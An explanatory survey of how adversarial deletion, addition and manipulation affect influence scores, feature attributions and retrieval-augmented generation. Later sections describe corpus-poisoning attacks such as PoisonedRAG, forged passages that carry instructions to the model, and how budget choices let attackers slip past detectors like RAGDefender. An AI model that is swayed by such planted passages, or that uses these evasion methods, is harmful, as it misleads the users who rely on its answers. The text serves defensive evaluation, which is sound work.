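Adding up the scores of individual points can miss the most damaging set. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) illustrates this with a line fitted to five points. Point A has the largest effect by itself, so a search that deletes the most damaging remaining point at each step starts with A. But the most damaging set of three is the three leftmost points, which don't include A, and deleting them makes the line flat. The search can't find this set because it never puts A back.

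The effect of a set is *joint* when it is larger than the sum of its members' separate effects. A point is *masked* when it belongs to the worst set but doesn't rank high enough individually to be selected. Near-copies can cause both problems, because deleting one changes little while the others remain.

For a line through the origin with slope β, Konrad and Kuschnig give an exact formula for the effect of deleting a set S:

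- β − β without S = (the sum of xr over the points in S) / (the sum of x² over the points that remain)

Here r is a point's residual, y − βx. The numerator is a simple sum, but the denominator shrinks with every deletion, so each deletion increases the effect of the others. Ordinary influence scores keep the denominator fixed at its full-data value.

A dataset consists of point A at (1, 3), three identical points P at (2, 2.5), and point B at (1, −4). The least-squares line through the origin has slope 14/14 = 1.

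| Point | xr | x² | Fall in slope if deleted alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2/13 ≈ 0.15 |
| Each P | 1 | 4 | 1/10 = 0.10 |
| B | −5 | 1 | −5/13 ≈ −0.38 |

Suppose the attacker wants a negative slope and can delete three points. The three largest influence scores belong to A and two of the Ps. They add up to 4/14, which gives a predicted slope of 0.71. The actual slope without these points is 0.2, which is still positive. Deleting the most influential remaining point at each step leads to the same set. But deleting all three Ps lowers the slope by 1.5, to −0.5. Deleting one P alone lowers it by only 0.1, so the three separate effects add up to 0.3, a fifth of the joint effect.

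Konrad and Kuschnig's algorithm finds the right set without trying every combination. It starts with a guess η for the largest possible fall in the slope and gives each point the score xr + ηx². It selects the k points with the highest scores, calculates the actual fall from deleting them, and uses that as the next guess. In the example:

- With η = 0, A scores 2 and each P scores 1. The algorithm selects A and two Ps, and the slope falls by 0.8.
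- With η = 0.8, A scores 2.8 and each P scores 4.2. The algorithm selects the three Ps, and the slope falls by 1.5.
- With η = 1.5, A scores 3.5 and each P scores 7. The selection is the same, so the algorithm stops.

This works because a set lowers the slope by more than η only if its scores add up to more than η times the sum of x² over all the points. In the last round that product is 1.5 × 14 = 21. The three highest scores add up to exactly 21, so no other set of three can lower the slope by more than 1.5.

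The algorithm matched an exhaustive search in all of Konrad and Kuschnig's simulations that were small enough to check. With a million points and 100,000 deletions, it took less than 0.2 seconds. Because it finds the true worst case, it can also prove robustness. If deleting the worst set of each size up to k doesn't reverse the conclusion, no attacker who can delete up to k points can reverse it. The upper and lower bounds on leverage are then equal, as they are for the vote-margin certificate.

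Konrad and Kuschnig also compared the algorithm with the step-by-step search on real data. The step-by-step search usually came close to the largest possible effect, although it often chose different points to delete. On data from a trial of small loans in Mongolia, it made a poor choice of deletion when trying to lower the estimate, and its shortfall grew with the number of deletions.

The exact method works for a single slope, including one adjusted for other variables, but not for most models that are nonlinear or have many outputs. The Bradley–Terry model is nonlinear, so Huang and colleagues had to rely on scores for single votes. They acknowledge that masking could have hidden smaller sets of votes, so fewer than 92 deletions may be enough to reverse the MT-bench result.

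### Why ordinary influence functions underestimate removals

Influence functions can also give the wrong effect for a single training example, especially when a model has many parameters for each example. If few other examples resemble it, training can make the model fit it closely even when its label is wrong. The ordinary influence function uses the small error that remains, so it underestimates how much the example has changed the model.

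Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct for this by recalculating the curvature of the loss without the example. In the notation used for Koh and Liang's formula, with H now the sum of the examples' second derivatives instead of their average, the estimated changes in the parameters from removing example i are

- ordinary: H⁻¹gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the example's loss
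- rescaled: (H without example i)⁻¹gᵢ

For linear and logistic regression, the rescaled estimate equals the ordinary estimate divided by 1 − hᵢ, so it takes little extra work. Here hᵢ is the example's leverage score, which measures how strongly the example determines the model's prediction for it. In least squares, the rescaled estimate is exact when one example is removed. The average hᵢ in least squares is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. With ten parameters and a million examples, the correction is negligible. With half as many parameters as examples, the ordinary estimate for a typical example is about half the true effect.

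The mean of ten values is a simple case, with one parameter and hᵢ = 1/10. The ordinary forecast was that deleting the value 9 would lower the mean by 0.8. Dividing by 1 − hᵢ = 0.9 gives 8/9, or about 0.889, which is the exact change, since the mean falls from 1 to 1/9.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested both methods on five classification tasks with images, emails and sound recordings, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples at a time. The rescaled estimates nearly always agreed closely with retraining, while the ordinary ones were usually too small. On a task of telling cats from dogs, the ordinary estimates also ranked sets of examples in the wrong order, which would not happen if every example had the same hᵢ.

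Rubinstein and Hopkins also tested the methods on poisoned examples. They took a test image from a truck-and-automobile task, gave it the wrong label (in one case, labeling an automobile as a truck), and added it to the training data. They then estimated how much removing it would change the trained model's output for that same image. The ordinary influence function tended to underestimate the effect, while the rescaled version came much closer. A defender who searches for suspicious examples with the ordinary version could therefore overlook one that has strongly affected the model. However, the experiment measured the accuracy of the estimates, not how many poisoned examples a defender would catch, and they say they don't expect their method to be a secure general defense.

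Rescaling doesn't account for joint influence, because the estimate for a group is still a sum. In the example with five points, it gives the correct effect of 0.1 for each P, but predicts 0.3 for all three together instead of 1.5. A *Newton step* recalculates the curvature once for the whole group, and in least squares it is exact for groups of any size. But every candidate group needs its own calculation, so an evaluator can't find the worst one by sorting.

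*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) proves when the Newton step's extra computation is worthwhile for logistic regression on normally distributed data. Suppose the model has d parameters and k of its n training examples are removed. For the worst choice of k examples, the Newton step's error grows like (k² + kd)/n², and the gap between the Newton step and the influence function grows like (k² + k^½d^(3/2))/n². With ten removals and a thousand parameters, the gap is about ten times the error, ignoring constants and logarithms. If k is much larger than d, both are close to k²/n², and the result no longer shows that the Newton step is better. The proof assumes that n is much larger than both k² and d².

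### Deleting data and inventing it

An attacker who cannot reverse a conclusion by deleting data may still be able to reverse it by adding one invented value. For example, if ten values all equal 1, their mean stays at 1 however many the attacker deletes, but adding a single value of −11 to the ten makes the mean negative. The next table compares this sample with the earlier one, which also has ten values and a mean of 1.

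| What the attacker can do | Ten values from 9 to −4 | Ten values of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete values | 2 | Impossible |
| Add any values | 1 | 1 |
| Add values between −4 and 9 | 3 | 3 |

*Number of changes needed to make the mean negative.*

Deletion can also reverse a result with fewer changes than addition. In the first sample, a reversal takes two deletions, but three additions if the added values must stay within the range of the original data. Leaderboard votes are limited in a similar way, since each can only record a win, a loss or a tie. The number of deletions needed to reverse a result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of additions needed.

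If an attacker can blank out data points and the system ignores blanks, the attacker never needs more replacements than deletions to reverse a result. Replacing two votes would be enough to change the leader in the Chatbot Arena data. A test based on deletion gives no such limit for an attacker who can only insert documents.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager point out that gross-error sensitivity and the deletion method can disagree in either direction. One extreme point can move a least-squares result by any amount, yet reversing that result can require deleting many points if the effect is large compared with the noise. Conversely, deleting a few points can reverse a result from data with no outliers if the effect is small.

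Adding a group of training examples can change a result by a different amount than removing it. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) estimate a group's effect on a quantity such as a model's test loss as the sum of two terms. The first is the usual sum of the examples' individual influences, and the second measures how the examples interact. Adding the group instead of removing it reverses the sign of the first term but not the second. If the terms for removal are 0.3 and 0.1, removing the group raises the loss by 0.4, but adding an identical group lowers it by only 0.2. In their tests on models from logistic regression to a small image network, including the second term brought the estimates for removed groups closer to the results of retraining. Both formulas start from a given group of examples, so measuring how far an attacker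 who invents data could move a result still requires a search over what those examples could contain.

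## Testing whether a score predicts successful attacks

An operator who can't attack every input thoroughly needs a score that takes less computation and predicts which inputs an attacker is most likely to exploit. Dependence scores, leverage estimates and even document length are candidates, and the same test works for each.

### The procedure

1. Specify the attacker's budget, goal and knowledge.
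2. Compute the score for every case on the clean system, and fix it before running any attack. A case can be an input, a question or a whole system.
3. Run the system without an attack, and remove the cases that already give the target output.
4. Attack the remaining cases equally often, with attacks of a kind that played no part in computing the score.
5. Report the rank correlation between score and success rate, the success rate in each band of scores, and the share of all successes among the top-scored cases.

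Step 3 matters because a system that already answers 1952 would turn every attempt into a "success", although the attacker changed nothing.

Suppose a system approves payments based on six inputs. The evaluator estimates each input's leverage with one kind of forgery, then attacks each input 20 times with another kind. Rank 1 is the highest.

| Input | Dependence rank | Leverage rank | Successes in 20 attempts | Success rank |
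|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Purchase order | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Supplier's email | 3 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Bank record | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Supplier's website | 5 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Chat message | 6 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If d is the difference between an input's two ranks and there are n inputs without ties, it is

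- ρ = 1 − 6 · (the sum of d²) / ( n(n² − 1) )

For dependence, the squared differences are 9, 16, 4, 1, 9 and 9, which add up to 48, so ρ = 1 − 288/210, or about −0.37. For leverage, only the invoice and the chat message differ in rank, by one each, so ρ = 1 − 12/210, or about 0.94.

| | Dependence | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, ranks 1 and 2 | 5% | 52.5% |
| Success rate, ranks 3 and 4 | 32.5% | 20% |
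| Success rate, ranks 5 and 6 | 37.5% | 2.5% |
| Share of the 30 successes in ranks 1 and 2 | 7% | 70% |

An operator who could protect only two inputs would stop 21 of the 30 successful attacks by protecting the two with the highest leverage scores, but only 2 of the 30 by protecting the two with the highest dependence scores. Picking two inputs at random would stop 10 on average. The correlation alone doesn't show this difference, because it penalizes swapping the bottom two inputs as much as swapping the top two.

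Six inputs are too few for a reliable test. Of the 720 possible orderings, only six give a correlation of 0.94 or more, but about a quarter give −0.37 or less, so the negative result for dependence could easily be due to chance. When all the inputs tie, as in systems M and O, where every dependence score is zero, the correlation is undefined and the operator can't use the score as a guide.

Some simple measures predict more than one kind of failure. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports that three measures, including a language model's reserve on the clean input, ranked failures across different families of input changes. These changes were not attacks. Most rewrites that caused a failure did so in only one of the tested answer orders, so an evaluator who tests each case in a single format may mistake an effect of that format for a weakness of the case.

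### Scoring and testing with the same attack

A leverage estimate will almost always predict the results of the attack it came from, so repeating that attack shows only that the measurement is repeatable. Suppose an evaluator tests M and O by inserting one passage labeled "official correction", and O scores 1 while M scores 0. These scores would correctly predict the effect of more passages with the same label, but not the effect of three unlabeled forgeries, which change the answers of both systems.

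How different the test attack needs to be depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Rewording the same forgery is enough to check that the score doesn't depend on the exact text. Predicting the success of real attackers requires other kinds of forgery, preferably from people who didn't help design the score. An evaluator can report the correlation for each test, and the drop from the first to the second measures how closely the score is tied to the attack used to produce it. Two attacks can also share a hidden component, such as an unreliable judge of what counts as a success, whose errors can raise the correlation.

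### What faithfulness tests measure

Dependence scores have a similar problem, because the usual way to test them is to delete inputs. *Faithfulness* is the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects how a model behaves on a particular input. Two common tests start from the set R of highest-scoring features. With s as the probability that the model gives to its original answer, they are

- comprehensiveness = s(the full input) − s(the input without R), where higher is better
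- sufficiency = s(the full input) − s(R alone), where lower is better

Researchers still use both for language models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), for example, computes them with R as the top 10% to 50% of the tokens.

The two tests can rank the same explanations differently. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 after reading three passages. Passage 1 states the answer, passage 2 is a copy of passage 1, and passage 3 adds support. The probability is 0.6 with passage 1 alone and 0.2 with passage 3 alone. It stays at 0.9 if only passage 1 is removed, because the copy remains, and falls to 0.6 if only passage 3 is removed. An explanation that names passage 1 therefore scores better than one that names passage 3 on sufficiency, where a smaller drop is better (0.3 against 0.7), but worse on comprehensiveness, where a larger drop is better (0 against 0.3).

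Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such tests formalize different claims, so the choice between them should depend on what the explanation is for. They rewrite eight tests in a common form, in which an evaluator chooses comparison inputs, assesses the model's output on each, and combines the results, using an average in seven tests and a correlation in the eighth. The evaluator is not allowed to use the model's output to choose the comparisons, which rules out searching for the most damaging forgery. Deletion tests can't separate M from O either, so a score can be perfectly faithful in this sense and provide no information about leverage.

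An older test does involve an attacker. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, searched for the smallest change to the top-scored features alone that would alter a model's decision. They compared the results with a deletion test, which measures the model's output after replacing the top-scored features. The table gives some of their results, averaged over 100 ImageNet photographs. Lower is better in both columns.

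| How the pixels were ranked | Deletion test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 143 | 60.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 257 | 46.3 |
| Gradient | 277 | 45.5 |
| At random | 315 | 56.1 |

SHAP did best on the deletion test but worse than a random ranking on the adversarial test. The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.37 across all nine rankings, including the random one. On handwritten digits it is 0.87, so the tests can also largely agree. The adversarial test covers only small changes to pixels, and the search may have missed even smaller changes that would have worked.

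Hsieh and colleagues also found circularity in the deletion test. SHAP and integrated gradients used a baseline of zero, and both did much better when the test replaced deleted pixels with near-zero values than when it used bright or random values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a clearer case, in which the test checks whether the scores add up to the change in output, so methods built to guarantee this pass automatically.

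### Where a change is largest and where it matters

Measures taken inside a model can conflict too. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, 2026) studied which layers (processing stages) of a language model are responsible when typos, scanning errors and similar noise make it fail. They measured a layer's *sensitivity* by how far the noise shifted its internal values. To measure its *causal responsibility*, they copied in the layer's values from a run without the noise and counted how many failures this repaired.

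In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3, the two measures had correlations of between −0.72 and −0.88 across layers. In Llama-3, for example, the disturbance grew with depth, but restoring the early layers repaired the most failures. Only these two models in the comparison passed a reliability check, which required that restoring every layer at once repair at least 80% of the failures. Gemma-2-9B had a positive correlation of 0.39, but restoring every layer repaired only 60% of its failures. Neighboring layers behave alike, so each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations. This makes the negative sign more trustworthy than the exact figures. Neither the sign nor the figures are evidence about deliberate attacks.

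In some models, no single layer may be responsible for a failure. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) reports on failures that occurred after the input was reworded without changing its meaning. Restoring one layer repaired 71.7% of these failures in Llama-3, but 5.0% in Mistral and none in Qwen.

Labiosa and colleagues also give an example of a score that fitted earlier results but failed on a new model. In their first three models, two measures taken from the unmodified model correlated with how well a small trained add-on worked at each layer (absolute correlations of 0.54 to 0.75). The measures then predicted that the add-on would work best at layers 8 to 11 of a Qwen model, but it did worst there, lowering accuracy by 7.8 percentage points. A score chosen because it matches past attacks also needs to be tested on systems that weren't used to choose it.

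### Attackers who know the score

Once operators use a score to decide what to inspect or whom to pay, other people have a reason to manipulate it. In the six-input example, suppose someone manipulates only one score, moving the supplier's email from first to last in the leverage ranking without making it harder to exploit. The correlation falls from 0.94 to 0.09, and the share of successes in the top two falls from 70% to 37%.

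The manipulator may be the model's supplier. Yuan and Dasgupta (2024), in *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks*, consider a distributor who adds a hidden step that reassigns a model's finished scores among a batch of applicants according to gender. If a woman has 0.9 and a man has 0.4, the step swaps them. The average is 0.65 before and after, and Shapley values depend on averages, so

- v(S with gender) − v(S) = (the sum of the reordered scores − the sum of the original scores) / N = 0

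Gender therefore gets a Shapley value of exactly zero. Standard SHAP software only estimates these values, and its approximations can reveal the manipulation. On a German credit dataset, the software ranked gender as the most important feature for 67.1% of applicants when the distributor reordered everyone. When the reordering affected only the top 15%, it ranked gender first for 1.7% of applicants, but second for another 25.8%.

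A direct test of leverage is more likely to work here. An auditor can change one applicant's recorded gender, keep the rest of the batch the same, and see whether that applicant's score changes. Yuan and Dasgupta suggest checking that the model treats the same input consistently, but this requires extra runs, and some ranking systems legitimately score an applicant differently depending on who else is in the batch.

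Contributors of training data can inflate their own scores. In *federated learning*, several organizations train a shared model by sending updates to a server while keeping their data private. The server may use attribution scores to divide credit or payment. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) simulated ten participants and had the lowest-scoring one add synthetic examples to its training. On one image dataset, its share of the credit rose from 0.055 to 0.168 and its rank from tenth to second. Across nine combinations of dataset and model, it finished between second and seventh. Participants who already ranked high gained little.

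Accuracy fell in six of the nine combinations, by up to 4.4 points, although Gao and colleagues describe the attack as preserving accuracy. In the combination with the largest gain in rank, accuracy rose from 76.8% to 77.6%. A server that monitored accuracy closely might detect some of these attacks. Discarding unusual updates, a common defence against poisoning, caught the attacker in at most 2% of rounds, compared with 10% for guessing. Gao and colleagues know of no defence designed for this kind of attack.

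In one comparison attack, the same participant trained on wrong labels instead. The shared model's accuracy fell by 12 points, but the participant's share rose slightly, to 0.059, and its rank improved from tenth to eighth. A payment scheme based on these scores would have rewarded the participant for damaging the model.

An attacker can also hide by deliberately creating joint influence, spreading an effect over several inputs. The attack needs only three forgeries among M's five passages, but if the attacker adds a fourth, removing one passage no longer causes a tie, and every passage has a removal score of zero. To find the forgeries, a defender has to remove passages three at a time, which takes ten runs instead of five. With 20 passages, trying every group of three would take 1,140 runs.

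### The breakdown point of an averaged attribution

Averaging attributions over many models makes them more stable, but it can also let one corrupted model control the result. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study *collinear* features, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, which carry much of the same information. Retraining a model with a different random seed can reverse how two such features rank by attribution. In their simulations, two single models ranked such a pair in opposite orders 16% to 19% of the time, and averaging over 25 models reduced this to between 3% and 4%.

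The average has a breakdown point of zero, as it does for any sample of numbers. Caraker and colleagues compare it with two alternatives:

| Way of combining the models | Breakdown point | Extra models needed for equal stability |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0% | None |
| 5% trimmed mean | 5% | 0.8% |
| Median | 50% | 57% |

The last column assumes normally distributed attributions. For 25 models, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest value for each feature, which protects against one corrupted model. The median of 40 models is about as stable as the mean of 25. This median tolerates 19 corrupted models, not 20 as Caraker and colleagues say, because it averages the middle two values, and 20 corrupted values on the same side would include one of them.

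The breakdown point is zero only if attributions have no upper limit. If each model's attributions are shares that add up to 1, one corrupted model among 25 can change the gap between two features by at most 2/25, or 0.08. That could still reverse the order of two features with similar attributions, so an evaluator should report the gap as well as the order.

Caraker and colleagues also replaced up to 20 of the 25 models with adversarial ones, and the average rate of reversals fell from 7.5% to 4.7%. Reversals measure only whether rankings agree with each other, and a ranking that an attacker controls can be very consistent. The lower rate therefore isn't necessarily an improvement, and it doesn't show how far the attacker moved the attributions from their correct values.

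### Making scores harder to manipulate

Other defences limit how much a score can change when its inputs do. Tiny alterations to an image can greatly change its attribution map without changing the prediction. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) proves upper bounds on such changes for scores computed by removing features. The bounds grow with the size of the change to the input or the model, so they offer little protection when an attacker writes a whole new passage.

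Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, smooth the weights that integrated gradients give to features. On average, their attributions were about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method. However, stronger smoothing spreads the attribution more evenly, until important features no longer stand out. The method's average lead on three faithfulness tests was only 0.44%, because these tests use only the order of the features, not the sizes of their scores. An evaluator who relied on those tests would hardly have noticed the gain in stability.

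A ranking of training examples can also be certified. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, compute how far attribution scores could move if the training data shifted by a limited distance. They could certify the order of 68.7% of the pairs of examples in an image dataset when they used a distance adapted to the features the model had learned, but none with the ordinary definition of distance. Real attackers don't have to stay within that distance, and the certificate covers the order of the scores, not the model's decision, so a stable ranking by dependence can still be a poor guide to leverage.

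Even with these defences, an evaluator still needs to test the score against people trying to beat it. After the ordinary test, the evaluator can repeat step 4 with attackers who know how the score works and try to succeed through inputs that it ranks low. In the six-input example, this would raise the number of attempts from 120 to 240. If the share of successes among the top-scored inputs then drops sharply, the operator can still use the score to find accidental weaknesses, but shouldn't leave low-scored inputs unprotected.

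## Retrieved documents

To succeed, a planted passage has to reach the top k search results and then sway the model's answer. A system can be weak at either stage, and a single success rate for the whole attack doesn't show which stage needs fixing.

### Measuring the two stages

To test the first stage, an evaluator adds forged passages to the collection, runs the search for each question, and counts how often the forgeries reach the top k. This doesn't require a language model. To test the second, the evaluator puts the forgeries directly into the retrieved set, whether or not the search would have found them, and compares the answers with and without them. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) calls this an "in-set" test. In an "in-corpus" test, the search has to find the forgeries, so the result covers both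 stages.

If a system never gives the attacker's answer without reading a forgery, then for any one question

- P(success) = P(the forgery reaches the top k) × P(the answer changes, given that it does)

Multiplying each stage's average success rate across many questions can give the wrong overall rate. Suppose half the questions are well documented, so that a forgery reaches the top k results 10% of the time and, once there, changes the answer 10% of the time. For the other half, both rates are 90%. Each stage averages 50%, and multiplying these averages gives an overall success rate of 25%, but the true rate is (1% + 81%)/2 = 41%. An evaluator should therefore test the whole system as well as each stage.

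Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested the whole system. They used PoisonedRAG, a published attack whose passages match the question and assert a chosen wrong answer. When they planted five passages per question in a collection of 5.2 million, the planted passages took all five places in the retrieved set for all 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions need facts from more than one article. Retrieval is harder when an attack also needs a particular genuine passage to be retrieved. In another of their experiments, the search returned both the planted passage and the genuine one it needed for only 149 of 311 questions.

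Many other recent experiments insert or edit passages after the search, so their success rates apply only if the search would have retrieved the attacker's text.

### Random errors and chosen ones

Random errors in the retrieved text gradually reduce answer quality. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, replaced retrieved chunks of text with random ones from the same collection. The answers' average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 0.548 when 10% of chunks were replaced, 0.485 at 20% and 0.442 at 30%. The language model, FLAN-T5-base, is small and old. The noise-free runs are also a poor baseline, since they scored only 0.510 with two chunks per question and 0.426 with five.

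A random chunk does harm mainly by replacing a useful one, whereas a forgery also supplies a wrong answer. In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) compared the two kinds of harm on 700 multiple-choice questions, using the same search software throughout. Qwen3-32B answered 100% of them correctly with accurate documents, 99% with uninformative filler on the right topic, and 30% with documents that stated a wrong answer. Across five models, filler lowered average accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, while false documents lowered it by 25 to 71. In both the filler and false-document tests, every retrieved document had the same kind of fault, so the figures apply to an attacker who controls the whole retrieved set.

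Irrelevant passages are harmless only if the model is allowed to use what it already knows. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, told a version of Llama 3.1 8B to answer only from the context provided. The model answered 83.7% correctly with no passages and 77.6% with its normal retrieved passages, but when given three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs.

Fasolino's main experiment edits up to three retrieved passages by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting negations. It replaces an earlier version that could not be set to corrupt zero passages because of a programming error, so the "no attack" results came from runs with one corrupted passage. Fasolino withdrew that baseline, the headline drop in accuracy, a ranking of the three kinds of edit, and a claim that unsupported answers became rarer under attack. The new version also counts the edits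 that the software actually made. When set to change a number in all three passages, the software succeeded only 6% of the time. It usually failed because a passage contained no number it could change.

| Passages altered, out of three | Correct answers lost | Answers that repeat a false detail | Answers that decline to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
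| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The first column of results covers only questions the system answered correctly before the edits. An attacker who wants any failure succeeds much more often here than one who wants the system to repeat a false detail. The figures are rough because there were only 37 distinct questions. The 95% confidence interval for three altered passages, for example, runs from 51.5% to 92.0%. The rows also cover different mixes of questions, because some passages contained nothing to edit.

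Dekel and colleagues tested 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, using passages that GPT-4o wrote to support a chosen wrong answer. The table gives the share of Llama-8B's responses that contained the attacker's answer when the model was given ten passages.

| Forged passages, out of ten | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 41% | 36% |
| 2 | 77% | 55% | 47% |
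| 3 | 82% | 66% | 55% |

The first forged passage accounts for most of the attack's success, and nine honest passages offer little protection against it. Reading five passages instead of ten raised the success of a single forgery only slightly, to 68%, 47% and 41%. Dahal and Xiong found the same on HotpotQA, where one planted passage per question produced the attacker's answer 60 times out of 100 with five retrieved passages and 59 times with ten. With five planted passages, retrieving ten helped more, lowering the figure from 96 to 78. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, did little better, giving the attacker's answer 57 times with one planted passage and 95 times with five.

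One forgery can also be much less effective than this. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) placed one PoisonedRAG passage among ten and took the honest ones from Google Search. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded only 5% to 11% of the time across five models, compared with 36% in Dekel and colleagues' test. Better honest passages may partly explain the difference, though the models and forged texts also differed. When the forged passage contained an instruction to the model instead of false evidence, the success rate rose to between 22% and 73%. Testing only false evidence would therefore have greatly underestimated how much one passage can affect the model's answers. None of these experiments used the leading models of late 2026, which may respond differently.

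### Four answers to every question

A defence can change answers even when there is no attack, and can cause the error it is meant to prevent. Dahal and Xiong therefore record four answers to each question, keeping the model, the attacker's target and the other settings the same. In the table, r is the share of questions on which the system gives the target answer.

| Retrieved passages | No defence | Defence |
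|---|---|---|
| From the clean collection | r_c0 | r_c1 |
| From the poisoned collection | r_p0 | r_p1 |

Let P be the share of questions on which the defence removes the target answer under attack, and J the share on which it introduces one. Then

- net reduction: N = P − J = r_p0 − r_p1
- change without an attack: H = r_c1 − r_c0
- contrast: Γ = (r_p0 − r_c0) − (r_p1 − r_c1) = N + H

The usual way to report a defence is P/r_p0, the share of successful attacks that it prevents, which ignores J.

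Dahal and Xiong tested adapted versions of published defences on Llama-3-8B. One of them, TrustRAG, filters out suspicious passages and then has the model reconcile the rest with its own knowledge. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, counting every answer that contained the target text, the results for 100 questions were

| Retrieved passages | No defence | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| From the clean collection | 17 | 29 |
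| From the poisoned collection | 60 | 60 |

TrustRAG prevented 20 of the 60 target answers and introduced 20 others, so N is 0, although by the usual measure it prevented a third of the attacks. KeywordAgg, which has the model read the passages separately and combines keywords from its answers, prevented 15 and introduced 15. With five planted passages, TrustRAG prevented 65 target answers and introduced one.

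Γ is misleading in this example. The attack adds 43 target answers without the defence and 31 with it, so Γ is 12. This improvement comes entirely from the 12 extra target answers that TrustRAG gives when there is no attack. The leverage curve has the same weakness because it also subtracts the success rate without an attack. A defence can lower the curve by making the system wrong more often when there is no attack, so evaluators should report the absolute rates as well.

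### Mentioning an answer and endorsing it

An answer can contain the attacker's target without supporting it. A system that replies "one source gives 1952, but the others say 1932" has resisted the attack, but a test that searches for "1952" would count the reply as a failure. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers behind TrustRAG's balanced result. They found that 16 of the 20 apparent preventions were genuine, but only six of the 20 apparent introductions were. In the other 14, the defended system mentioned the target while questioning or rejecting it.

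GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each answer endorsed the target. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of 100, with one planted passage per question.

| Defence | HotpotQA, text match | HotpotQA, endorsed | Natural Questions, text match | Natural Questions, endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| KeywordAgg | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| Warning in the prompt | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |
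| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |

On Natural Questions, KeywordAgg is the best defence when attacks are measured by text match, but TrustRAG is the best when they are measured by endorsement. On HotpotQA, the same change of measure takes TrustRAG from no apparent effect to the largest effect of any defence. Telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence made it endorse the attacker's answer more often on both datasets.

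The judge reached no verdict on 9 to 13 answers in each of these groups, so the true numbers could be somewhat higher. When it did reach a verdict, it agreed with human readers on 64 of 69 answers. It was much less useful for measuring how much worse TrustRAG makes answers when there is no attack, because it reached no verdict on 147 of TrustRAG's answers to 200 HotpotQA questions. TrustRAG often gives long explanations, and it's unclear how many of them would have helped a user.

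These results also affect the figures from Dekel and colleagues, which come from text matching. Dekel and colleagues report that an AI judge gave the same pattern, but the absolute success rates could still be too high.

### Detectors that work only for some budgets

A forged passage written to match a question often gets a much higher similarity score than the honest passages. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for a large gap between the retrieval scores and makes the system decline to answer when it finds one. They set the threshold so that about 1% of clean retrievals would trigger it. On HotpotQA, the detector caught 59 of the 60 target answers with one planted passage and none of 96 with five. On Natural Questions, it caught 32 of 64 with one planted passage and 1 of 92 with five.

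The gap disappears when forgeries fill the whole retrieved set, because they all have high scores. Another detector, which uses the lowest score in the set, ranked every fully forged HotpotQA set as less suspicious than every clean one. Reversing its rule would have separated them perfectly, but Dahal and Xiong didn't do this because it would have meant tuning the detector on the attack used to test it.

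RAGDefender has the opposite weakness. It detects forged passages by their similarity to each other, so it needs at least two. Dekel and colleagues tested it on HotpotQA with five retrieved passages. With one forgery, attacks succeeded 70% of the time against RAGDefender and 68% without it. With two, they succeeded 32% of the time against RAGDefender and 77% without it. An attacker who knew that a system used RAGDefender would therefore do better with one forgery than with two. Dekel and colleagues' own method, which stops the model from connecting one document with another while it reads them, lowered the success rate to 41% for one forgery, but only to 63% for two. Combining the two methods gave rates of 50% and 28%.

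A detector's success at one budget is not evidence that it works at other budgets, so evaluators need to report the whole leverage curve with the defence in place, starting from a single forgery.

### Which passages a wrong answer needs

Removing passages after an attack shows which ones the wrong answer depends on. Dahal and Xiong planted one passage per question and found 46 HotpotQA questions on which the attack produced a target answer that the clean system had not given. Removing the planted passage reversed the answer on 45 of them. On Natural Questions, it reversed the answer on 60 of 62 such questions.

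When the model received each forged passage without the other forgeries, at least one was enough to produce the target answer in 57 of the 60 successful HotpotQA attacks. With five planted passages, this was true in all 96 cases. The attacker's passages usually duplicate each other's effect, so removing them one at a time may change nothing.

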